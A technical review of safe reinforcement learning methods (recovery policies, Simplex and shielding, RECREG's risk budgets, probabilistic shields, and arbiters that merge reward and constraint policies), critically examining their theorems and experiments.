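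The paper's solution is to give the task policy an extra reward for agreeing with the recovery policy in dangerous states:

b(s, a) = α·f(Q_risk(s, a))·(a · a_rec).

The function f rises from near 0 to 1 as the risk increases, and α sets the size of the bonus. The last factor is positive when the two actions point in similar directions and negative when they oppose each other. The task policy therefore gradually learns to turn away by itself.

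The researchers tested the trained task policies with the recovery policy switched off to see what those policies had learned on their own. The table gives averages over ten runs, and the two bonus rows use different forms of f.

| Training | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| With recovery policy | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| With recovery policy and bonus (sigmoid) | 22.2 | 4.3 |
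| With recovery policy and bonus (Gaussian) | 22.6 | 5.8 |

The bonus clearly made the task policy safer and only slightly reduced its reward. It helped the complete system much less. With the recovery policy active during training, the ratio of average reward to average cost rose only from 2.56 to about 2.67. The paper doesn't report how often robots got stuck with and without the bonus, so it is unclear how well the bonus solves the original problem.

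A simpler measure is to use two thresholds. The recovery policy could take over at a risk of 0.25 and keep control until the risk falls below 0.15, which would prevent rapid switching. But the robot might still not get round the obstacle, since π_R could drive it back to the same spot. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) addresses this by requiring a margin of progress towards the goal before control returns to the learned policy. If this margin is larger than the progress the next rejected action can undo, the system can switch only finitely many times before it reaches the goal. When actions are numerical, the agent can also avoid an abrupt handover by blending the two policies' actions.

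Switching between the policies sometimes declines on its own during training. Shithil and Liu saw repeated handovers near the edge of failure early in training, but the recovery policy intervened less often as the task policy improved. This depends on the recovery policy being good enough to keep the agent from failing while the task policy learns.

In simulations by Daneshmand and colleagues, a recovery policy takes over when a walking robot's height or tilt leaves a safe region, which the researchers gradually enlarge during training. They combined this trigger with Recovery RL's relabelling in an on-policy algorithm, without a learned critic. On two robots, where the recovery policy succeeded at least 97% of the time, this reduced falls during training by factors of about three and ten. On a third robot, Ant, the recovery policy succeeded only 70% to 91% of the time, and the agent fell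 about 52,000 times, compared with 38,000 for an agent with no recovery policy. The agent never learned to avoid states from which recovery often failed.

Their own method also trains the main policy to imitate recovery actions, but only from successful recoveries. This reduced falls on Ant to about 870. Versions without this selective imitation reached the target reward in at most two of ten runs, while the full method reached it in all ten. The result suggests a weakness in the 2023 paper's bonus, which rewards agreement with the recovery policy even when following it ends in a crash.

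These reductions assume that a recovery policy is already available, but training one also causes falls. Excluding those falls, the method reduced falls on Ant by a factor of 43 compared with ordinary training. When the researchers counted all of them against a single training run, the factor dropped to 2. Reusing the recovery policy for several tasks would spread those falls over more training runs, but only helps if the policy works well enough. In a fourth environment, where the available recovery policies were too weak, the agent fell about three times as often with one as without. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before training any task policy with it.

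## When switching comes with a safety guarantee

Recovery RL does not bound the number of violations. Its safety depends on a learned critic, a tuned threshold and a recovery policy that may fail. In an older approach, control engineers start with a trusted controller and a safety proof, then add the untrusted controller.

### From Simplex to shields

In 1998, Seto and colleagues described the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers upgrade control software while the system is running. The new controller operates the system, but a simple, trusted controller takes over before the system leaves the region where the trusted controller can keep it safe. Engineers therefore need to verify only the trusted controller and the switch.

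*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar idea to learning agents. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For example, a rule might say that a valve, once open, must not close again within three seconds. The designer also supplies a simplified model that covers everything the real environment might do. A program then treats the problem as a game against an environment that makes the worst possible moves, and finds all the states from which the agent can avoid ever breaking the rule. The shield replaces any action that could take the agent out of this set, so a car heading for a cliff has to brake while it can still stop.

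The guarantee holds from the first step of training, because the shield's check does not depend on what the agent has learned. But Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a classical shield blocks every action that could later lead to a violation, even a very unlikely one. If a robot's wheels occasionally slip, the shield may keep it from going anywhere near an obstacle.

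Allowing a small risk at each step does not limit the total risk. If every action may carry a 1% risk, an agent that takes the full 1% at each of 100 steps has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of violating the constraint. Heck and colleagues prove that a common type of probabilistic shield, which compares each action with the safest one available, has this weakness.

### Whose risk should the arbiter predict?

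RECREG keeps Recovery RL's two policies and aims to bound the total risk. Goodall and Belardinelli test each action that π_R proposes by estimating the probability of a violation if the agent took that action once and then followed the recovery policy forever. The critic of Thananjeyan and colleagues instead estimates the risk under the executed policy, in which π_R regains control as soon as it proposes an action that passes the test.

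Suppose a robot is at the door of a room that contains a ledge, and the risk threshold is 5%. Entering is harmless, but early in training the arbiter often fails to recognise the danger of the ledge, so the robot falls on 20% of its visits. A critic for the executed policy estimates the risk of entering at 20%, and the arbiter stops the robot from entering. If the recovery policy took over just inside the room, however, it would avoid the ledge, and the risk might be only 0.1%. RECREG therefore lets the robot in and needs to block only the step over the ledge.

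The executed policy's risk falls as the arbiter learns about the ledge, so the arbiter may eventually let the robot into the room, although the robot collects little new data about the room while it is kept out. But the arbiter can still block some actions unnecessarily even if all the estimates are exact. Suppose the robot's path crosses two loose planks with solid ground between them, and each plank has a 3% chance of giving way. Under the executed policy, the first plank has a risk of 5.9%, because π_R would go on to cross the second. The arbiter blocks the first plank, so the robot never reaches anything useful on the ground between the planks. RECREG gives the first plank a risk of 3% and lets the robot cross it.

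But the second plank also has a risk of 3%, so a fixed threshold of 5% would allow both and let the total reach 5.9%. RECREG therefore has to track the risk the agent has already taken.

Another advantage of predicting the recovery policy's risk is that this risk does not depend on π_R, so the critic does not have to track a reward policy that changes throughout training.

### The theorem and a gap in its proof

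Let ε be the limit on the probability of a violation in the whole episode, and let εₜ be the limit at step t. The arbiter executes π_R's action at step t only if the risk of taking it and then following the recovery policy is below εₜ. The theorem states that the executed policy violates the constraint with probability at most ε if three conditions hold:

- From every starting state, the recovery policy alone has a risk below ε.
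- The limits ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … add up to at most ε.
- The arbiter's risk test is correct.

The first condition ensures the agent starts with a safe enough option. The second turns many separate permissions into a limit on the total. The third is by far the hardest to meet in practice.

The result holds for any reward policy, even a random one, because the proof makes no assumption about how π_R chooses its actions. An episode divides into stretches, each of which starts with an action from π_R and includes any recovery actions that follow. The arbiter has checked that taking this first action and then recovering for ever has a risk below εₜ. The stretch follows that plan but ends early if another proposal from π_R passes the test, so the chance of a violation during it is also below εₜ. Adding these bounds over all the stretches gives a total risk of at most ε.

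The published proof leaves out the risk from any recovery actions taken before π_R first acts. Suppose the robot starts on a slippery slope. Under the recovery policy, it has a 4% chance of falling on the way down to level ground, where that policy is perfectly safe. The overall risk limit is 5%, divided into 0.05% for each of 100 steps. The arbiter rejects π_R's first proposal, and the recovery policy brings the robot down in one step. π_R then uses almost its full allowance on each of the other 99 steps. The total risk is about 1 − 0.96 × 0.9995⁹⁹ ≈ 8.6%, even though all three conditions hold.

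A correct bound is the recovery policy's risk at the start plus the sum of the step limits. The designer can restore the 5% guarantee by subtracting the starting risk from the budget, which leaves 1% for π_R in this example. If the recovery policy has no risk at the start, the original theorem is correct.

### Spending a risk budget

The simplest scheme divides the risk budget equally among the steps, so a 5% budget over 100 steps allows 0.05% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli say this is typically too conservative. The scheme forbids any action with a 0.1% risk, even if it is the only risky action in the episode.

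For tasks without a fixed end, the suggested limit at step t is εₜ = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), where π is the number 3.14…. These limits add up to ε over an infinite number of steps. With a 5% budget, the limit is 3.04% at the first step, 0.03% at the tenth and 0.0003% at the hundredth. The agent therefore has much more freedom at the start than later, regardless of where the hazards are.

A running balance adapts better to the situation. But subtracting the whole predicted risk of each action counts the same danger repeatedly. If a 2% risk lies several steps ahead, two steps towards it reduce a 5% budget to 1% before the robot has faced any danger. In practice, Goodall and Belardinelli subtract only the risk p of a violation on the current step and adjust the remainder for the fact that the agent has survived:

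new budget = (old budget − p) / (1 − p).

The theorem does not cover this rule, because the limits at successive steps add up to far more than ε. The rule can exceed the budget. Suppose an action leads with probability 10% to a place where the recovery policy fails 40% of the time, and otherwise to a place where it never fails. The predicted risk is 4%, so the action passes a 5% limit. The action can't cause a violation immediately, so the budget is still 5% in both places. In the dangerous place, the recovery policy takes over and fails 40% of the time, while in the safe place π_R can incur the full 5% risk. The total risk is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%.

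*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids this by dividing the budget before the outcome is known. In its method, ProbShield, the agent chooses an action and a budget for each state that might follow. The probability-weighted average of these budgets can't exceed the current budget, and each must be at least as large as the lowest risk achievable from its state. In the example, the dangerous place needs a budget of 40%, which uses 4 of the 5 percentage points and leaves 1%/0.9 ≈ 1.1% for the safe place.

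ProbShield's guarantee applies during training as well as afterwards, and the best policy it permits is close to the best safe policy overall. ProbShield requires known transition probabilities, at least for the parts of the environment that affect safety. It also gives the agent much more to learn, since the agent must set a separate budget for each possible outcome of an action.

An arbiter that sees only one course of events can't guarantee safety without blocking some safe policies. Heck and colleagues prove this with a simple example. A coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an action that always causes a violation. The overall probability of a violation must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the bad action in only one of the rooms meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both does not. When the agent is in the left room, the arbiter can't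 tell what it would have done in the right one, so it must either block some safe policies or allow an unsafe one. ProbShield avoids this problem by making the agent commit to a budget for each room before the toss.

Heck and colleagues also describe two extreme ways of dealing with this uncertainty. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the places it did not reach. It never blocks a safe policy, but it can allow an unsafe one. RECREG's running balance has a similar flaw, because an agent that lands in the safe place can use up risk that was already needed for the dangerous place. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the places the agent did not reach. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted only the actions that a classical shield would.

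Their preferred method builds a list of permitted choices from experience. It adds a choice only if the worst policy the enlarged list allows would still meet the limit. The shield therefore blocks a new choice the first time it comes up and can permit it only from the next episode. Updating the list during an episode would break the guarantee, even if every version of the list is safe on its own.

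### Teaching the reward policy which actions are blocked

The reward policy also has to learn from proposals that the arbiter rejects. Recovery RL labels the outcome of the recovery action as if π_R's proposal had caused it. RECREG uses a masked update, which sets the learning target for Q(s, a) to

- r + γ max Q(s′, a′) if the arbiter would accept action a in state s
- 0 if it would reject the action.

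Without the mask, π_R could keep a high estimate for an unsafe action that the arbiter wrongly let through early in training. The mask moves that estimate towards zero once the arbiter starts to reject the action. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that relabelling does not solve this problem, but they report no experiment that changes only the update rule.

The mask works only if rewards are never negative, so that zero is the lowest possible value. Media streaming, one of the paper's own test tasks, breaks this assumption because the agent loses a point whenever it refills a data buffer quickly and otherwise earns nothing. A blocked action with a value of 0 can therefore look better than a permitted one with a value of −1. The arbiter would still block the action, but π_R could keep proposing it. Adding 1 to every reward would satisfy the assumption.

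Under the theorem's conditions, the masked update converges to the policy with the highest reward among those that choose only permitted actions. This policy is optimal for the given step limits, but dividing the same 5% budget differently might allow a better one.

### Three levels of knowledge

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the arbiter obtains the risk.

In the exact mode, the designer knows the probability of every transition but not the rewards. Before training, a program computes the safest recovery policy and the risk of every action, so the risk test is correct from the start.

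In the model-based mode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities by counting what happens after each action. Before each step, it uses these estimates to calculate the risk over the next H steps. The guarantee is now statistical and requires a number of visits to every combination of state and action that grows in proportion to

(H/ε′)² × (number of states),

where ε′ is the permitted error in the risk. The mini Pacman test has 8,124 states, and the researchers used H = 20 and ε′ = 0.0005. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, that is about 13 trillion visits to each combination. The statistical guarantee therefore has no practical force in this test, although the estimates may still be good enough to be useful.

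In the model-free mode, the agent learns the probability of a violation within H steps without estimating transitions. The proof holds only in the limit where the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. This requirement conflicts with the arbiter's purpose, which is to stop the agent from trying dangerous actions.

Looking only H steps ahead requires the further assumption that whenever an action's total future risk reaches the threshold, its risk within H steps does too. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop, which will crash within a bounded time. The assumption is less plausible for slow damage. If an action starts a leak that destroys a machine 1,000 steps later, a test that looks 20 steps ahead will miss it.

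### How well it worked

The experiments covered small environments with ten random seeds each. The figures are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, so they do not show how many violations the agents committed before then. The table compares the exact mode with ProbShield. "Safety" is the share of episodes without a violation.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG return | RECREG safety | ProbShield return | ProbShield safety |
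|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4 | 95.1% | −26.0 | 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.000 | 100.0% | 0.933 | 97.8% |
| Colour bomb (version 2) | 99% | 26.3 | 99.7% | 19.0 | 98.5% |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.966 | 99.3% |

RECREG earned more reward on every task. It fell slightly below the safety requirement in media streaming, as ProbShield did in colour bomb. Both shortfalls are within one standard error, so chance could explain them. RECREG's could also have come from its running balance, which may have let it exceed the budget.

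The difference in returns is weaker evidence than it looks. Goodall and Belardinelli list a single risk limit of 1% for ProbShield, while the media streaming task allows 4% and bridge crossing allows 5%. If they used 1% throughout, ProbShield was solving a harder problem on those two tasks, and its safety of 99.0% in media streaming is consistent with this. ProbShield also used a neural network, while RECREG stored its Q-values in a table. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference in returns to ProbShield's large set of actions, which is plausible, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the action set from the effects of the other differences.

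The next table shows the two modes that have to learn the risks. The fixed-penalty agent uses the same type of Q-learning as RECREG but subtracts a constant for each violation. The Lagrangian agent adjusts its penalty during training. Each cell gives the return, then the safety.

| Task (required safety) | RECREG, model-free | RECREG, model-based | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
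| Media streaming (96%) | −21.7, 96.1% | −22.9, 98.5% | −22.3, 97.5% | −25.0, 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing (95%) | 1.00, 99.8% | 1.00, 99.8% | 1.00, 99.8% | 0.00, 95.9% |
| Colour world (95%) | 0.91, 99.6% | 0.71, 98.0% | 1.00, 99.8% | 1.00, 97.4% |
| Colour bomb, version 2 (99%) | 21.4, 98.0% | 18.5, 98.6% | 20.5, 87.7% | 21.4, 93.8% |
| Mini Pacman (99%) | 0.91, 89.4% | 0.06, 98.4% | 0.93, 88.3% | 0.98, 89.1% |

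RECREG was clearly safer in colour bomb. The paper's description sets the required safety at 97.5%, but its results section says 99%, and both modes of RECREG meet only the lower figure. In bridge crossing, the Lagrangian agent never reached the goal, but the fixed penalty worked as well as RECREG. In colour world, both single-policy agents met the safety requirement and earned more reward than RECREG.

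In Mini Pacman, the results depended heavily on how well the agent knew the risks. The exact mode earned almost the full reward and met the 99% requirement. With the same switching rule but learned risks, the model-free mode had violations in about 11% of episodes, roughly as many as the Lagrangian agent. The model-based mode came close to the requirement but rarely collected the food.

The experiments also included Recovery RL, which the researchers describe as overly conservative. However, in most of the environments they set its threshold to the overall limit divided by the episode length, which in bridge crossing is 5%/400 = 0.0125%. Recovery RL's critic already estimates the risk of the whole remaining episode, so dividing the limit makes the test far stricter than a 5% limit requires, whereas RECREG starts each episode with the full 5%. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about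 which policy's risk an arbiter should predict, although the theoretical argument for RECREG's choice still holds.

### What remains with neural networks

For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with DreamerV3, a method that trains a neural network to predict how the environment will respond. Before each step, the agent simulates 512 futures in which it takes the proposed action and then follows the recovery policy for 30 or 50 steps. It switches to the recovery policy if the average predicted risk is above 1%.

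The argument that π_R can be arbitrary still applies, but the numerical guarantee does not. A limit of 1% on each of 1,000 steps adds up to 1,000%, so the theorem no longer usefully bounds the total risk. A total budget of 5%, spread evenly over the steps, would allow only 0.005% per step, and 512 simulations can't measure so small a risk. Even estimating a risk to within one percentage point with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 simulations under the paper's worst-case bound. More simulations would not correct errors in the learned model either, and if the model leaves out a hazard, all the simulated futures will look safe.

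Inaccurate predictions also make it less clear which critic to use. In *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the critic of a trained recovery policy was the worst of the three triggers tested, probably because it detected danger too late. RECREG's test is right in theory if the estimates are exact, but it may need an extra safety margin when they are learned.

In practice, RECREG still reduced violations considerably. In the submarine game Seaquest, one rule required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG enforces such rules by including progress towards a violation in the state. Its violation rate was 0.00025, compared with 0.0018 for an unconstrained agent, and its average score was slightly higher (2,700 against 2,440). A Lagrangian agent violated the rule slightly less often, at 0.00019, but scored only 580.

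In three robot navigation tasks, RECREG cut the violation rate by about 89% to 96% relative to an unconstrained agent, but it earned 22% to 62% less reward. Its results were almost the same as those of an earlier shielding method by Goodall and Belardinelli, so these tasks provide little evidence that the new design is better.

### Choosing only among safe controllers

A designer can avoid checking arbitrary actions by giving the agent only controllers that are already known to be safe. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to a point and hover there. The controllers were all stabilising but differed in how strongly they corrected errors. The agent learned which one to use at each moment, and was rewarded for accurate, smooth flight and penalised for switching.

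This approach needs no risk critic or recovery policy, and the agent can explore freely. The guarantee requires one set of safe states that every controller keeps the system inside. If such a set exists, the agent can safely switch between controllers in any order. However, it can't discover a manoeuvre that none of its controllers can produce.

The researchers compared the trained policy with versions that chose a random controller some or all of the time. Each version flew 40 times for 10 seconds, or 1,000 steps.

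| Random choices | Average reward | Average switches | Unsafe flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1,873 | 26.8 | 0 |
| 10% | −1,914 | 206.3 | 0 |
| 30% | −2,143 | 514.8 | 0 |
| 100% | −2,353 | 987.3 | 0 |

Training improved the reward and greatly reduced switching, and there were no unsafe flights at any stage. This supports the claim that safety came from the set of controllers rather than from what the agent learned. However, 40 flights without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

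The proof is also incomplete because it shows only that each controller's own measure of error stays bounded while that controller is in use. The resulting safe sets can differ between controllers, and rapid switching between two stable controllers can make a system unstable. A single error measure that works for all the controllers would close this gap. Keeping each controller in use for long enough can also prevent the instability. Tsai and colleagues describe a minimum holding time, but the random policy switched on almost every step, so the limit can't have had much effect in that test.

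## Combining the two policies' preferences over actions

An arbiter that switches between policies can only take an action that one of them proposes. Mixing their preferences removes this limit, so the agent can choose an action that is second best for both. This helps when each policy's highest-scoring action scores very badly under the other. However, mixing two policies that perform well separately can also produce an agent that never does anything.

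### Averages, products and sums

Glazier and colleagues convert each policy's Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Let p_R(a) and p_C(a) be the resulting probabilities, and let λ be the weight on the constraint side. An arbiter can then merge the preferences in several ways:

- The highest-value rule picks the action with the largest single Q-value from either policy. Glazier and colleagues call this the greedy rule.
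- The weighted average draws action a with probability (1 − λ)p_R(a) + λp_C(a).
- The weighted product draws action a with probability proportional to p_R(a)^(1 − λ) × p_C(a)^λ.
- The sum picks the action with the largest value of (1 − λ)Q_R(s, a) + λQ_C(s, a).

The product and the sum rank the actions in the same order, because each probability is proportional to exp(Q) and the weighted product is therefore proportional to exp((1 − λ)Q_R + λQ_C). The only difference is that the product draws an action at random according to the resulting probabilities, while the sum always takes the top one. Designers also use products to combine language models. Glazier and colleagues tested neither the product nor the sum.

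Suppose Pac-Man is next to an edible ghost and has two possible moves, with these scores:

| | Eat the ghost | Retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value, π_R | 6 | 4 |
| Q-value, π_C | −4 | 3 |
| Probability, π_R | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Probability, π_C | 0.001 | 0.999 |

With the sum at λ = 0.5, the agent retreats, because retreating scores 3.5 against 1. The agent eats the ghost about 8% of the time with the product and 44% with the average. It always eats the ghost with the highest-value rule, because that action has the largest Q-value in the table, 6.

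A product lets either policy veto an action, because a factor close to zero makes the whole product small. An average gives π_C no such veto here, because π_R alone contributes 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 to the probability of eating the ghost, whatever π_C's probability is. To bring the total below 1%, the designer would have to raise λ to about 0.99, which would nearly remove π_R's influence on every other decision as well. With the product, a λ of about 0.73 brings the probability below 1%.

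Either policy can veto an action, so π_R can also block the only safe one. The veto is not absolute, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. A designer with a hard constraint has to set the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero directly, and then needs a fallback for states where π_R gives zero probability to every action that π_C permits.

The highest-value rule can select an action however low its Q-value is under one of the policies. In the setting of Glazier and colleagues, the rule reproduces π_R. They define the learned penalties as never negative, so subtracting them from the task reward cannot raise an action's Q-value, and the largest Q-value in any state comes from π_R.

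Averaging can also fail to favour a compromise action. In an example from the same paper, π_R gives three actions the probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and π_C gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The middle action's average probability is 1/3 at every λ. All three actions tie at λ = 0.5, and one of the outer two is ahead at any other λ, so the middle action is never the single most probable one. With an equal-weight product, the outer actions each score √(1/6 × 1/2) ≈ 0.289 and the middle one scores 0.333. Normalising these scores gives the middle action a probability of about 0.37, and it remains the most probable action under the product for any λ between about 0.37 and 0.63.

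### The deliberation model

Glazier and colleagues use this example to argue for a more elaborate arbiter based on multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT). In this psychological model, a person considers one attribute of the options at a time and gradually builds up a preference. In their illustration, a student choosing lunch thinks sometimes about taste and sometimes about health. In the arbiter, the options are the actions and the two attributes are the preferences of π_R and π_C.

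The model has three matrices. The evaluation matrix M contains the softmax probabilities, with one row per action and one column per policy. The contrast matrix C compares each action with the average of the others. For three actions, it has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 elsewhere. The feedback matrix S determines how earlier preferences carry over. In the lunch illustration, its diagonal entries are 0.9, so each preference loses a tenth of its strength per step. The other entries are zero or slightly negative, and similar options inhibit each other more than dissimilar ones.

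At each step of the deliberation, attention falls on π_R with probability 1 − λ and on π_C with probability λ. The vector W(t) marks the selected column, and the preferences P change as follows:

V(t + 1) = C × M × W(t + 1)

P(t + 1) = S × P(t) + V(t + 1).

All preferences start at zero. Deliberation ends either after a fixed number of steps, when the arbiter takes the action with the highest preference, or as soon as one preference reaches a threshold.

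In the three-action example, attending to π_R changes the preferences by −1/4, 0 and +1/4. The third action's change is 1/2 minus the average of 1/6 and 1/3. Attending to π_C changes the preferences by +1/4, 0 and −1/4. If the agent attends first to π_R and then to π_C, the third action ends at about 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.025 and the first at +0.025, so the agent takes the first action. In the opposite order, it takes the third. Recent attention therefore counts for more, and the choice is random even though each step follows a fixed formula.

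The paper's first theorem is that MDFT can produce choice distributions that a weighted average can't. The proof uses the compromise effect, the finding that people often prefer a middle option to two extremes. Glazier and colleagues say that MDFT with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 reproduces this effect in the example, and cite psychological work by Busemeyer and Diederich for this claim.

Their equations do not support this. The middle action gains nothing at any step, and the feedback from the two outer actions cancels out because the middle action is equally similar to both and their preferences are always equal and opposite. Its preference therefore stays at exactly zero while one of the others is above zero. Adding random noise to the preferences would let the middle action win sometimes, but the published equations contain none. The product favours the middle action without any deliberation.

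A second theorem says that MDFT can produce any distribution over actions. The proof uses a model that has one attribute per action, attends to each attribute with the desired probability of that action, and stops after one step. The proof is correct, but its attention weights are simply the desired distribution, and an arbiter for two policies has only two attributes. Whether two attributes are enough to reproduce every weighted average is an open question. Glazier and colleagues fitted two-attribute models to 100 random averages and matched them closely, with a mean Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.024, where zero means that two distributions are identical.

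### The test on 100 grids

Glazier and colleagues then compared the arbiters on 100 random grids like those they had used to test constraint learning. For each grid, they generated 200 demonstrations from the best policy under the true constraints and used these demonstrations to learn the penalties. They varied λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran each arbiter 200 times on each grid at each setting. At every setting, MDFT reached the goal in fewer steps than the weighted average, broke fewer constraints and incurred lower penalties. Its paths were also closer to the demonstrations, especially when λ was large.

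They suggest that averaging dilutes the constraints, while MDFT can concentrate on π_C for many steps. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because at λ = 1 the weighted average is identical to π_C. Even then, the weighted-average agent samples its actions from π_C's probabilities, whereas MDFT always takes π_C's best action. Under softmax, a move that loses 4 more points than the best move is about 2% as likely, so an agent that samples occasionally takes a worse move, and in these grids that sometimes violates a constraint.

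The same difference probably matters at other settings. Over a long deliberation, MDFT tends to select the action with the highest weighted average, while the method it is compared with samples from softmax probabilities and so also selects lower-ranked actions. A fair test would compare MDFT with an arbiter that always takes the action with the highest average, or the highest weighted sum of Q-values. Without that comparison, the results show that softmax sampling works poorly for crossing a grid, but they don't establish that deliberation is a better way to merge two policies.

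The test also can't show whether the trade-offs resemble people's, because it had no human demonstrators. In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues used MDFT itself as the standard for human behaviour. Their agent has a fast solver, which picks the move that has earned the most reward in its past experience, and a slow solver, which runs MDFT on the Q-values of the two policies. A third component accepts the fast solver's move or calls the slow solver, depending on the agent's experience in that state, the fast solver's confidence, and the time left.

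Each version of the agent made 1,000 trips on each of 10 grids. The combined agent earned more reward and took less time than either solver alone. It relied mostly on MDFT at first, but after about 450 trips it used the fast solver more often because it had collected enough good moves to copy. Its paths were also closer to MDFT's than the fast solver's paths were, as expected for an agent that contains MDFT. An arbiter can therefore save time by reserving slow deliberation for unfamiliar states.

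One of the published tests seems to be reversed. It flags a trip as going badly if the ratio of the reward so far to the usual reward at that point is at most 80%. Every move subtracts at least 4 points, so these rewards are negative, and a ratio below 80% means the trip is going better than usual.

### Two good policies that wait for ever

Suppose an agent stands between two doors, and going through either one ends the episode. Door A is worth 10 points to π_R and nothing to π_C, while door B is worth 10 to π_C and nothing to π_R. The agent can also wait, which earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-values are as follows:

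| | Door A | Door B | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_R | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| π_C | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 18 |

π_R values waiting at 9 because it could go through door A on the next step, and π_C does so because it could go through door B. Each value is correct if that policy controls the next step. But the two can't both be in control, so the 18 points add up two futures that exclude each other. On the next step the agent faces the same table, and it waits again. It never collects a point, although either policy alone would earn 10 immediately.

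The agent would get stuck even if the doors were unequal. If door A were worth 12 and door B 8, waiting would still score 18, more than either door. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call such a state an attractor. With prizes r₁ and r₂ and discount factor γ, the agent waits whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is greater than both prizes. For equal prizes, this happens whenever γ is above 0.5.

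The error comes from swapping a maximum and a sum. A single agent pursuing both aims would value the next state by the highest total that one action can achieve there, max Σ Q. Adding separately trained Q-values instead uses Σ max Q, which assumes each policy can take its own best action. Σ max Q is never smaller than max Σ Q, and the gap is widest in states where the policies disagree most, which are the states where the designer needed a way to choose between them.

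An attractor doesn't require a waiting action. In one of the paper's examples, three fruits lie two steps away in three different directions, and a wall blocks the fourth. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9, a move towards a fruit scores 2.36 and bumping into the wall scores 2.43, so the agent bumps into the wall indefinitely. Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors can't occur if, for every policy, no action is worse than losing a turn. Some scheduling problems meet this condition, but navigation usually doesn't, because a step towards one goal is often a step away from another.

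The highest-value rule goes through one of the doors at once. A weighted average at λ = 0.5 has a 73% chance of leaving at each step. The equal-weight product waits 96% of the time and takes about 28 steps on average to leave. It favours actions that are a close second choice for both policies, which is why it succeeded in the three-action example and fails here. Waiting looks like a compromise by its Q-values, but unlike the middle action in that example, it isn't one in practice.

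MDFT can make the agent wait or leave, depending on what the matrix M contains. With softmax probabilities, as in the 2021 paper, the preference for waiting falls further behind at every step, so the agent leaves. With Q-values, as in the follow-up by Ganapini and colleagues, the agent usually waits unless attention stays on one policy for several steps in a row. Their grids are unlikely to expose the problem, because both policies head for the same goal and every move loses points.

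### Values that account for the arbiter

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already identified the remedy. In their design, each subagent has its own reward function and sends a Q-value for every action to an arbiter, which takes the action whose Q-values have the largest sum. They found that this gives the best overall policy if the subagents learn with Sarsa, but not if they learn with Q-learning. Q-learning updates a Q-value as if the subagent's own best action will come next, whereas Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next.

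In the two-door example, suppose both policies learn with Sarsa and the agent keeps waiting. The value of waiting falls towards zero for each policy, because waiting leads only to more waiting. The doors still score 10, so the agent goes through one. If it settles on door A, the value of waiting is 9 for π_R and 0 for π_C, so the total no longer exceeds 10.

Laroche and colleagues call this approach empathic planning and prove that it leads to the best overall policy if every policy observes the full state. They compare it with two alternatives. The first keeps the original Q-values but lowers the discount factor. At 0.4, waiting between the doors scores only 8, but the agent becomes short-sighted, since a reward ten steps away keeps less than a thousandth of its value. The second, agnostic planning, computes each Q-value as if all later actions will be random. Each policy's Q-value for waiting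 is then about 4.3, so the agent takes a door. But the agent will also refuse to cross a bridge, because the assumed random steps would probably take it over the edge.

They tested all three in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with up to 75 fruits and two randomly moving ghosts. Each fruit earned 1 point, and touching a ghost lost 10. A separate learner handled each possible fruit position. With ordinary Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.9, the character went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 gave nearly optimal play, and so did empathic planning at 0.9. Agnostic planning rarely finished the maze. With random noise added to the rewards, empathic planning did better than Q-learning at 0.4, even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

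This remedy requires a designer who trained π_R and π_C separately to retrain both with the arbiter in place, because each set of Q-values now has to describe the executed policy. Changing λ changes that policy, so the old values no longer apply. This is a difficulty for methods such as *Strategy Masking* (2025), which keeps the values of different behaviours separate so that a user can switch some of them off when the agent acts. If the agent learned the remaining values while the others were still active, they describe its earlier policy instead of the one it now executes.

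With the values corrected, the summed Q-function also equals the one a single agent would learn from the weighted sum of the rewards. The two-part design therefore behaves no better than an agent trained on the merged rewards, though it may learn faster. Its remaining advantage is an itemised account of each decision, for example that a detour gives up 3 points of task reward and avoids 40 points of expected penalty. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues use separate values to explain decisions in this way. They note that many earlier algorithms gave inconsistent values, which make poor explanations, and they use a variant of Q-learning that provably converges to the correct ones.

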